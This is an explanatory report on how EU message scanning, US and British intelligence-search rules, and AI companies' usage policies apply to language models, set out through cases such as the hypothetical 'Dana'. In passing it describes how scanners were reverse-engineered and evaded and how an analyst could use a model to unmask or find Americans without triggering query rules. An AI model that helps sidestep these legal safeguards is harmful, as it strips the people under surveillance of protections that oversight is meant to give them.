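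To find *new images*, companies use a classifier, a program trained on confirmed abuse images and harmless ones to estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. It has to make distinctions that people also get wrong, such as whether someone is 17 or 19, and it can't determine why a photo was taken. In 2021 Google flagged pictures of a toddler's swollen genitals that a father in San Francisco had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

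*Grooming* means winning a child's trust to abuse the child, and much of it happens in text. An adult might ask how old the child is and whether a parent ever looks at the phone, then suggest moving to another app and keeping a secret. An aunt planning a surprise party could send most of the same messages. No database of confirmed grooming messages exists to match new messages against, because each conversation is new and the evidence is in the order of the messages and who is writing to whom.

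Language models could change this kind of scanning most, because they can follow a long conversation in slang, which older tools that score words and phrases do badly. They add nothing to hash matching, and specialised image classifiers already exist. Language models are also much easier to repurpose than hash scanners. An operator could redirect a language model from grooming to strike organising by rewriting one sentence of its instructions, whereas somebody would have to supply a hash scanner with pictures of the new target.

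The law now in force, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), allows companies to scan text only with technology that is "not able to deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse. This wording dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and is hard to reconcile with a language model, which distinguishes grooming from family chat by interpreting what is said. A company could argue that a small model trained to produce a single score complies, because nobody learns anything else from it. A general chatbot instructed to look for grooming almost certainly doesn't comply.

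The same law limits grooming detection to signs such as an age difference and the likely presence of a child. A person has to confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The law doesn't allow companies to scan audio.

### Checking messages on the phone

A company that runs an end-to-end encrypted service has no readable messages on its servers to scan. *On-device scanning*, also called client-side scanning, moves the check to the user's phone:

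1. The company builds a scanner into the app, with either a disguised list of hashes or a small classifier.
2. The user writes a message or attaches a photo and presses send.
3. Before encrypting anything, the app compares the photo's hash with the list, or has the classifier score the text.
4. If the scanner finds nothing, the app encrypts the message and sends it as usual.
5. If it finds a match, the app sends a report to the company or an authority, where a person may look at it. The app could also block the message.

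Supporters consider this compatible with encryption because the encryption doesn't change. The company never gets the key, someone intercepting the traffic still sees random characters, and a message that matches nothing never leaves the phone in readable form. Apple announced a system of this kind in 2021 for photos being uploaded to its cloud. It planned to keep its staff from seeing anything from an account until about 30 pictures had matched.

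Many security researchers think this defence misses the point of encryption, which is to let only the sender and recipient read a message. A virus scanner also reads private files, but it reports to the phone's owner. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises a 2021 argument by researchers including Bellovin and Schneier that on-device scanning is in effect bulk interception spread across every device.

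They also worried about who controls the list. Users can't tell from a hash what picture it stands for, so a government could have a protest flyer added without their noticing. Apple's answer was to use only hashes that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had each supplied. That would stop one government from quietly adding a flyer, but a parliament could still change the rule.

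Putting the scanner on every phone also lets attackers study it. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, people had extracted its hashing program from existing phones and made harmless pictures whose hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. Offenders could also alter an abuse image until it stopped matching. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

On-device scanning for grooming would be harder to defend. The model would have to be small enough to run on a phone, which would make it worse at recognizing hints and irony. A reviewer can't judge a score alone, so the app would have to send part of the conversation, and each false alarm would show a stranger something private.

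### From the 2021 rules to the vote of July 2026

An EU law normally needs the agreement of the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft. Negotiators from all three then meet in talks known as trilogues.

In December 2020, the EU's confidentiality rules for phone companies began to cover web-based email and messaging. This left some companies that were already scanning messages voluntarily without a clear legal basis for doing so. The EU passed a temporary exception in 2021, and in May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to scan messages.

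According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, the Parliament answered in 2023 that only a court should be able to order scanning, and only of users already linked to such offences. The governments could not agree on a position until Denmark, which was chairing the Council, offered to drop compulsory scanning altogether. The Danish note, quoted in Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*, cited concerns about fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and doubts that accurate technology existed. A leaked German record, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), reports that the Danish chair regretted that the proposal gave less weight to the concerns of the police.

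On 26 November 2025 the Council adopted this position, which would make voluntary scanning permanent. Talks with the Parliament began on 9 December. The temporary exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed extending it by two years. The Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension. After negotiations failed, it rejected the proposal on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). The exception lapsed a week later. Some companies kept scanning, which Meister calls illegal in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026).

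The Council revived the exception in July by sending the Parliament its own version for a second reading. Rejecting a text at that stage takes an absolute majority of all members, including those who don't vote. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) puts that majority at 360. (Some accounts give 361, which would be correct if all 720 seats were filled.) On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejection and 17 abstained, so the rejection failed even though more members voted for it than against it. De Brouwer and Macher's *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* counts 112 members who did not vote.

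The Parliament amended the text. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) lists 31 proposed amendments, of which a handful passed. According to the European Parliament's summary, these exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to messages that an on-device scanner would read before the app encrypts them. The Council approved the amended law on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). It is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 and runs until 3 April 2028.

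### The talks on a permanent law

The Parliament wants less scanning than the Council but would make some of it compulsory. It would let judges order a company to scan the messages of suspects, and would restrict voluntary scanning to known images and particular users. The Council would not force any company to scan, but would let companies voluntarily check all their users' unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming.

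Negotiators met on 29 September 2026 and agreed only on the tasks of a new EU centre against child abuse. They did not reach agreement on private chats, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Ireland, which was then chairing the Council, had proposed that companies file "search plans" describing their technology and safeguards, and aim their searches at parts of a service or, "where possible", at individual users. The German negotiators did not know what a search plan was. The governments feared that scanning only individuals would find less abuse material than current scanning does. The Irish chair later noted that it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model, according to Alexandersson (2026) in *Chat Control 2*.

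By late November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to scan for all three kinds of material, and France and Hungary refused to drop grooming from the list. The Irish chair called the Parliament's negotiators "hardline" and planned to take the matter to the leaders of the Parliament's political groups. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes this as a plan to bypass the negotiators. Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders.

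The governments' ambassadors were to discuss a new mandate on 2 December. Nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU in an open letter beforehand to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, has campaigned against the law for years.

The ambassadors met as planned. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), published that afternoon, reports no decision and says a deal is far from certain on 8 December, when the negotiators are next due to meet. By late May the institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But the German lawyers' association had since warned that a leaked Irish draft would remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning,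 which could allow companies, though not require them, to scan on the device. The phrase "will be applied" clearly rules out such scanning today, and without a phrase like it the question would probably end up in court.

If the negotiators fail on 8 December, the temporary rules stay in force until April 2028.

### What counts as an error

Real figures can make scanning look nearly perfect or hopeless, depending on which side cites them. When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, it relied largely on figures from the tools' makers, while opponents prefer figures from the police. The two sets of figures measure different things.

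| Figure | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| Known images, Microsoft's PhotoDNA: at most 1 in 50 billion | A harmless picture that matches one in the database |
| New images, a classifier by the charity Thorn: 0.1% of flags | A flagged picture in Thorn's own test that did not show abuse |
| Grooming, a Microsoft tool: 12% of flags | A flagged conversation that reviewers dismissed |
| German federal police, 2024: 48% of 205,728 reports | A report of something that is not a crime in Germany |
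| Irish police, 2020: 11% of 4,192 reports | A report that the police classed as a false alarm |

The PhotoDNA figure covers only accidental matches. If somebody had put a harmless picture in the database by mistake, every copy the software found would count as a success. Thorn's classifier reached its 0.1 percent at a setting that missed a fifth of the abuse images. Microsoft's 12 percent would rise if the tool checked a population where grooming was rarer, because of the base-rate problem.

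The German figure doesn't measure the scanners' error rate, because companies report under American law and some of what they report is legal in Germany. Many reports also come from public posts and cloud storage. But the police never see the false alarms that company reviewers reject, so the software may make more mistakes than the figure suggests.

The error rate for the Irish reports depends heavily on what counts as an error. Of the 4,192 reports, the police confirmed abuse material in 852 and classed 471 as false alarms, which left more than two-thirds in neither group. The error rate is 11 percent if only the false alarms are counted and 80 percent if all unconfirmed reports are.

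The Commission's implementation reports on the temporary rules have not settled this, though they should have. Its 2023 report found the data from companies and governments too patchy to say whether scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion. Critics have since quoted that assessment against the law. Reuter names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, as the companies that scan. From early 2027 they must use a standard form to publish how many errors each technology makes. That should make the companies easier to compare, though they will still report only the errors they notice.

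### The case for scanning

An abused child often can't tell anyone, especially if the abuser is a parent. The first sign that reaches the police may be a picture the abuser sent to somebody else. Scanning only suspects' messages would miss that picture, because the abuser isn't a suspect yet. Intelligence agencies had the same problem with selectors.

When the confidentiality rules changed in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. Over the next 18 weeks, the American clearinghouse for reports of online child sexual abuse received 58 percent fewer reports from the EU. Abuse is very unlikely to have fallen that much, so the police presumably missed cases they would otherwise have heard about. When the exception was about to lapse again in March 2026, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence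 Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

Finding known images matters even when the abuse ended long ago, because victims know that strangers are still sharing them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such material, calls hash matching effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. A coalition of children's-rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for scanning that also covers grooming, because a warning about grooming might come in time to prevent abuse, while a picture usually proves that it has already happened.

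The Commission adds that some companies hold back because the law keeps changing. Spain told the other governments that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, but finding videos on a social network is poor evidence that private chats should be scanned.

### The objections

Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers consider suspicionless scanning of private communication unlawful, and that they also rejected the compromise under discussion in June because it still involved a general search. The temporary law acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German lawyers' association, said that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies choose to do it. He wants scanning allowed only with a judge's order, and only for known material and named suspects, with lawyers' messages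 protected.

The governments reasonably doubt that the Parliament's targeted scanning orders would add much, because the police can already demand a suspect's messages from the company and search them. If the governments are right, the plan would protect privacy mainly by giving up most of what scanning now finds.

Scanning also misses offenders who switch to an encrypted app. The number of reports suggests that a great many don't switch, but the current rules cover less as more services encrypt by default. This puts steady pressure on lawmakers to allow on-device scanning, which de Brouwer and Macher say would undermine safe communication and the EU's own cybersecurity goals. Children need safe communication too. The temporary law mentions abuse victims who write to a trusted adult or a lawyer, and a grooming detector might well flag these conversations because they involve a child, an adult,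 sex and secrecy.

Hash matching on unencrypted services is the easiest to defend against these objections, because it is accurate and reveals almost nothing about people who don't have the images it searches for. Grooming detection could prevent the most harm, but it requires reading everyone's conversations, and a company that has installed it has most of what a state would need to search for dissent.

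### Britain's scanning power

The United Kingdom has already passed into law the kind of compulsory power that the EU governments dropped. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content in private messages as well as public posts. That content can include text, because the Act's definition covers sexual messages to children. Ofcom doesn't need a judge's approval, but it must first obtain an expert's report and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate.

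The Act makes no exception for encrypted messages. Before it passed, WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather stop serving British users than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The companies took this as a retreat, but the power stayed in the Act. In Britain, a vendor might only need to convince the regulator that its scanner works, whereas EU lawmakers would have to change the current law before companies could rely on it to scan encrypted messages.

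## Legal limits on searching intercepted communications

Intelligence agencies that intercept messages work under different laws from companies that scan messages. Bulk collection takes in people nobody suspects, so much of the legal protection applies later, when an officer searches the stored messages. Lawmakers and judges mostly had in mind an officer searching by name, phone number or email address, but a language model can find the same person without any of these.

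### Two American authorities

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets American agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a warrant for each person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the agencies' rules every year but not the individual targets. In 2025 there were nearly 350,000 targets. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to these targets, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many.

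The law expired in June 2026 after the House of Representatives left for a recess without passing a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Congress had still not renewed it on 20 November. Collection continues, and can do so until 17 March 2027, because the court approved the rules for another year in March. Some companies may not accept the court's approval as enough. In 2024, when the law was also close to expiring, two companies privately warned that they would stop complying if it did, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

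Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, covers most collection outside the United States. Agencies don't need a target, no court supervises them, and Congress doesn't have to renew the order. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, believes agencies almost certainly collect far more under the order than under Section 702.

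In Just Security in July 2026, Patel argued that language models weaken the *minimisation rules*, which limit how long agencies may keep Americans' messages and how they may share and search them. The rules under the two authorities are broadly similar, but those under the executive order are looser. For example, the FBI has no specific rules for searching material collected under the order for information about Americans.

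### Keeping messages for five years

Agencies must generally delete Americans' information after five years, unless a senior official states in writing that it serves a foreign-intelligence purpose. The deadline protects people partly because review is slow. Agencies can't justify keeping messages that nobody has looked at, so most should be deleted at the deadline.

A language model could review all of the intercepted communications and draft a justification for each one that seems useful. An official would still have to sign each justification, but spending one minute on each of 100,000 would take about 1,670 hours. Patel also expects analysts themselves to keep more material, in case a model later finds a connection they missed.

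Much simpler software has already caused a similar problem at the FBI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes automatic alerts that marked stored items, for instance to show that an email was empty. The deletion software could treat any marking as a sign that somebody had reviewed the item, and so keep it longer. The FBI could not tell afterwards which markings the alerts had made. The court thought this error did little harm because the items marked as empty contained little. If a language model labelled every message by topic and the deletion software treated those labels the same way, no message would be deleted on time.

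But a model could also make the rule work better. Agencies are supposed to delete irrelevant information about Americans when they find it, and an agency that reads only a fraction of the messages it collects finds very little. A model could find far more within days. Whether an agency used a model for this would depend on its instructions, and Patel is probably right that agencies have more incentive to keep information than to delete it.

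### Hiding names

When an agency shares a report, it usually *masks* an American's name by replacing it with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report and show a need to know it. The agency records the request and its decision.

Suppose a report says that USP1 teaches chemistry at a college in Ohio, spoke at a conference in Ankara in May and has a brother in the shipping business. An analyst could give these details to a language model and get a name within a minute, much as the re-identification experiments did with masked interviews. The analyst would not have to make a request that the agency could refuse. The model might also name the wrong chemist, and nobody would be responsible for correcting the mistake because there had been no official request.

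An agency could prohibit such questions and block them in its software. That would probably stop direct questions, but it would be harder to stop an analyst from asking for "background" on the conference in Ankara.

### Searching for a person nobody named

A search of raw Section 702 messages for intelligence must normally meet three conditions. Its purpose must be to find foreign intelligence, specific facts must suggest that it will find some, and it must not bring up much else. Extra rules apply if the search uses a term that identifies an American.

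Suppose Dana, an American in Ohio, writes to her uncle abroad: "I've got forty people for Saturday. We meet at the fountain and walk to the consulate." Her uncle works for a foreign ministry and is a Section 702 target, so the NSA has her message. An officer suspects the ministry is secretly paying for demonstrations in the United States and asks a language model, "Who is organising the protest on Saturday?"

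Search by meaning finds Dana's message even though she never used the word "protest". The model then processes what else she wrote to her uncle, and its output names Dana, whom the officer had never heard of, as the likely organiser and adds that she seems to be a teacher.

| Safeguard | Officer types Dana's email address | Officer asks who is organising the protest |
|---|---|---|
| The three general conditions | Apply | Apply |
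| Record of a term identifying an American | Required | There is no such term |
| Advance approval by a lawyer or supervisor, at the FBI | Normally required | Not required |
| Justice Department review afterwards | Every search | Only a sample |

The question is therefore regulated, although some accounts of this problem imply otherwise. An officer who asked it with no foreign connection to investigate would break the general rule. But Dana gets none of the extra protection that Congress intended for Americans, even though she ends up in the same position as someone whose address the officer had typed.

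A government lawyer could reply that the rules also treat a combination of details as an identifying term if it is likely to point to a specific American. That might cover "the teacher in Ohio whose uncle works at the ministry". The rule is much harder to apply to a "who" question, because the officer doesn't yet know who the person is.

The model might next search for Dana's email address to see who else she wrote to. That looks like an ordinary search for an American, whether a person or the model enters the address, so a well-designed system would stop and ask for approval.

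Past abuses were discovered partly because searchers had typed in people's names. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists improper FBI searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An auditor who sees 19,000 donors' names in a log knows that something is wrong. But a single question to a language model about "foreign influence in the campaign" could produce many of the same people and look legitimate.

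### The filter tools

The FBI avoided its search rules by letting agents filter messages with a drop-down menu. The menu listed everyone who had been in contact with a target, and an agent could select a person to see only that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had, but Justice Department lawyers eventually concluded that each selection was a new search, with the person's account as the search term. The lawyers did not have the records to check whether those searches had followed the rules, and the FBI switched the tool off by early 2025.

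In March 2026 the court objected to other filters, this time at several agencies. The ruling is secret, but according to a New York Times account relayed by Nextgov/FCW, narrowing the results to an American's messages turns a search about a foreign target into a search about the American. In April CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department was appealing. The government had 180 days to publish the ruling, according to The American Prospect (2026). *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the government had missed the deadline. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) calls the delay unlawful.

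If the Times account is right, the court looks at what a tool does as well as what the officer types. That would help Dana once the model started collecting her messages. It's less clear that it would help with the first answer, since the officer hadn't singled her out.

### The government's case

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) makes the best public case for the programme. The board's staff wrote it when the board had too few members to vote on it. NSA information from Section 702 appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. The staff credit the programme with helping to capture terrorists, protect infrastructure from cyberattacks and intercept drugs. They also say that searches for Americans helped avert threats to life.

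The briefing figure shows how much the agencies use Section 702, but not how much they would lose without it, and most of the examples are classified. Still, the messages of 350,000 foreign targets very likely contain some important information.

The FBI has also sharply reduced its searches for Americans, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff even worry that agents now avoid legitimate searches because of the paperwork and the fear of punishment. But the total rose between 2024 and 2025, from 5,518 to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), and searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839. The Brennan Center adds that the totals leave out searches made with the filter tools.

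Officials object to requiring a warrant every time they search intercepted communications for an American. They often run these searches at the start of an inquiry, before they have the evidence a judge would want, and the person may turn out to be a victim.

The board argued in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for suppressing dissent, since an agency can't use it to monitor everything an American says. This is a good argument against the more alarming scenarios, because the messages of an organiser who never writes to a foreign target aren't in the collection for a model to search. The argument is much weaker for Executive Order 12333, under which agencies can collect communications without choosing targets.

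### Would logging be enough?

The obvious reply to Patel is to record everything the model does. Software can store each question, each search the model runs, each message it fetches and the final answer. This record would be far better than the one the FBI had for its drop-down menu, and it would show that Dana's messages had come up.

In October 2025, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported on 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labelled as involving Americans. Government lawyers had reviewed all of them and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the basic test for a search, more than half of them only because of typing errors. In 18 cases, the agent lacked enough facts to justify the search.

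Those lawyers can review every search for an American only if agents label the searches correctly. In field-office reviews of 10,667 searches labelled as *not* involving Americans, they found 64 that did. Under the present rules, the question about the protest would correctly be labelled as not involving Americans, so an auditor could read the complete log and find nothing to report.

A log could protect Dana only if the rule depended on what the system returns as well as what the officer types. For example, the software could withhold any answer about an American until the officer justified seeing it. It would then have to identify Americans, which is hard to do from writing alone, as Llama's mistakes about Pakistani users showed. Phone numbers and account records would help identify some people, but not everyone.

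There would also be too many searches for lawyers to check. If 1,000 analysts each asked 20 questions a day and the model ran ten searches for each question, they would generate 50 million searches in a year of 250 working days, about 5,500 times as many as the lawyers reviewed. The lawyers could check a sample, or use another language model to pick out suspicious searches, though it might miss the same things as the first model.

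Logging therefore addresses Patel's complaint about missing records, but not the complaint that the rule doesn't apply. It would be most useful for catching an official who repeatedly asks about protests, since repeated questions are easier to spot than a single improper one.

### Does a machine's scan count as a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and a search normally requires a warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), courts find that a search has occurred when the government physically intrudes on a protected place or violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

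Federal appeals courts have accepted that agencies may collect Americans' messages to foreign targets without a warrant. The law is less settled on whether agencies may then search those messages for information about an American, which only one of these courts has considered. That case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident whom police arrested in 2011 as he tried to fly to Turkey on the way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and learned in prison that some of the evidence came from surveillance under Section 702.

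In 2019 the appeals court held that searching stored messages for an American is a separate event, which must itself be reasonable. The trial court then became the first federal court to hold that such a search generally needs a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The searches had taken place over many months, so the government could hardly argue that it had no time to ask a judge. The court still let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had followed the rules in force at the time in good faith. The case was back before the appeals court in March 2026. The secret court disagrees with the ruling and judges the programme as a whole, including the limits on targeting and retention.

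Hasbajrami's case concerned searches with terms linked to him, so it doesn't settle what happens when a model reads everyone's messages before an officer asks about anyone. Older cases point in different directions:

- In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a police dog sniffing a lawfully stopped car did not violate the driver's rights, because the dog could reveal only illegal drugs. Comparing pictures with a list of known abuse images is quite similar. A language model that can report on a person's health, marriage and politics is not.
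- In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for 127 days of a suspect's phone locations, even though the phone companies already held them. The judges were concerned with how much of a life such records reveal. This reasoning would apply well to a model that builds a profile from a thousand dull messages.
- In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but no employee had viewed. The automatic match had not ended the sender's privacy. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result a year earlier.

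The secret court has given the most direct guidance. In 2023 the NSA changed its rules so that "processing" no longer counts as a search. Processing includes any automatic step that identifies, labels or organises messages, as long as it doesn't show them to a person or use them for an investigation. The court approved the change, and in 2024 it approved a CIA tool that mines messages as they arrive. It reasoned that privacy suffers when somebody inspects or uses the information, and that preparing it for a later search intrudes very little.

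The tools' details are classified, but *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 student article in the Texas Law Review, says they probably resemble a search engine that uses language models. The article defends the court's approach and proposes a simple test of whether the machine makes private information observable to someone. If it doesn't, the article argues, the law should not restrict it until an analyst asks a question and gives a reason.

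This test is clear and would keep a person responsible for every search. But it might let an agency use a model to label each stored message "possible organiser" or "angry at the president" without justifying any of the labels. The model would then have made most of the judgements before an officer ran a search. The court's own wording is stricter in one respect, because it also covers a machine that acts on a message without showing it to anyone, for example by adding the sender to a list for questioning at the border.

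### Europe's test for bulk interception

In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed bulk interception in principle but required safeguards at every stage. A body independent of the government must authorise the interception at the start. The law must specify when an agency may intercept messages, how it selects and examines them, who it may share them with and when it must delete them. An independent authority must supervise the process, and people must be able to challenge it afterwards.

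Britain's old system failed for three reasons. A minister approved the warrants with no independent check. The applications did not describe the categories of selectors that analysts would use. And analysts did not need approval before using a selector linked to an identifiable person.

Two of these three faults concern selectors, so the judgment is awkward to apply to a language model. An agency could list "people arranging protests" as a category in its application, and a judge could refuse it, which would be a real safeguard. But the stricter rule about identifiable people would not cover the question that led to Dana, because that question named nobody.

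The court also assumed that computers first narrow down the messages and that the serious intrusion comes when an analyst reads what is left. A language model, however, interprets the messages while narrowing them down. A challenger could point out that the court wanted the strongest safeguards wherever an agency analyses information about a particular person, not only where a human reads the content. Using a model to write a profile of someone seems to count as such analysis. A government would answer that the model discards nearly everything and that officials never see what it discards. The judgment supports both arguments because the court did not have in mind a machine that could do the analyst's job.

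### Britain's current rules and the AI exemptions

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 fixed the first of these faults by requiring a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, to approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant. The warrant lists the purposes for which analysts may examine messages, and each examination must be necessary and proportionate. A tribunal hears complaints.

Under the Act, an analyst needs a separate warrant to select messages by criteria that refer to someone known to be in the British Islands, if the aim is to find that person's communications. This rule has the same gap as the American one. A question about who is organising a protest doesn't refer to a known individual, so the analyst might get the name of someone in Leeds without the separate warrant. The analyst would still need a permitted purpose.

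Newer laws on AI do little to fill these gaps because they mostly leave out intelligence agencies. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. If the police also use such a system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international human-rights law.

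Governments make these exemptions because an agency that registered its systems publicly, or explained them to the people it watches, would show its targets how to avoid them. This is a better reason for keeping particular operations secret than for having no binding rules on testing or accuracy, because inspectors with security clearance could check compliance with such rules.

Privacy International complains that British law repeatedly exempts the agencies in this way and concludes that they use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". The Data Protection Act 2018, for example, gives people some protection against decisions the intelligence services make entirely by computer, but allows an exemption where national security requires one. The group's conclusion is a little too strong, because the Investigatory Powers Act and the European Convention on Human Rights apply whatever software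 an agency uses. But those laws regulate interception and searching, and neither limits a model's error rate or requires anyone to test it.

### Reform bills in Congress

American reformers have spent years trying to require a warrant for searches that target Americans. The Congressional Research Service lists three bills in the current Congress that would do so for Section 702. How well they would protect Americans from searches by language models depends on their wording. If a warrant were required only to use an American's name or address as a search term, a model could still find that person's messages without one by searching for something else. Requiring a warrant to access an American's messages would protect them however the model had found them.

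A House bill from April 2026, in the text carried by congress.wiki (2026), would set a narrow limit by requiring a lawyer's approval when the FBI searches with a term that identifies an American. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* makes the general objection in its title, that agencies could prompt a language model instead of querying a database. The campaign group notes that Congress has concentrated on searches of the Section 702 database and on the data that agencies buy from brokers.

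The Government Surveillance Reform Act is the broadest proposal. Patel's organisation supports it, but Patel writes that lawmakers "must also address" language models, which implies that the Act doesn't adequately cover them. Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how they train their models, how well the models perform and how they affect Americans. Agencies would also have to show that the limits on keeping, unmasking and searching still work when officers use a model. They could test the search limits by adding invented Americans like Dana to a copy of the database and counting how often ordinary questions return information about them.

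Other groups have asked Congress to deal with AI before it renews Section 702. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, warns that a model could scan the database continuously for certain opinions. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) calls for closing the existing loopholes first. The timing matters because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has been signing contracts with AI companies for its classified networks.

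The outgoing Congress may renew Section 702 before the newly elected, Democratic-controlled one takes over. In November Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to do this by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act before the handover, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought for a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

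## Limits set by AI companies on government use

AI companies that sell to the Pentagon have their own surveillance rules, which can forbid things the law allows. Congress has not yet addressed the use of language models to search messages, so a company's contract may be the only text that mentions it. In 2026 the US government tried to make one company drop its limits.

### How a company can restrict a customer

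A *usage policy* lists forbidden uses, and every customer accepts it when opening an account. Large customers usually negotiate a contract, which can loosen the policy or tighten it. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. Finally, a company can monitor accounts for forbidden uses and close the ones it catches. How well all this works depends on whose computers run the model:

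| Limit | Company's own servers | Government's closed network | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or contract | The company can check compliance | Binding, but the company can't check | A licence may set terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Trained refusals | Work, with gaps | Work, unless the company supplies a more permissive version | Work until somebody retrains the model |
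| Monitoring | Yes | Not by the company | No |
| Ban | Immediate | The company can withhold new models | No effect |

The US military uses a version of Claude called Claude Gov through contractors' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't alter it or shut it down. The judge, Rita Lin, called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst broke the policy, Anthropic would probably find out only from a leak or from the government itself.

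### What the rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid ordinary customers to monitor or profile people without consent, and both then make room for governments.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | No monitoring, profiling or aggregating it without authorisation | No surveillance or profiling without consent |
| Judging people | No inferring sensitive attributes, and no predicting crime solely from traits or profiling | No profiling, scoring or dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents |
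| Government customers | Need review and approval for national security, intelligence and police work | May get contracts with different limits |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Forbidden even to approved agencies | Forbidden in the terms for the US military |

The OpenAI column is based on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. Their ban on inferring sensitive attributes would cover most of the experiments on age, health and politics described earlier. But OpenAI can grant exceptions to chosen partners, so the ban may restrict an intelligence agency less than a landlord who wants to profile tenants. OpenAI does require human review before anyone automates a high-stakes decision in intelligence or police work.

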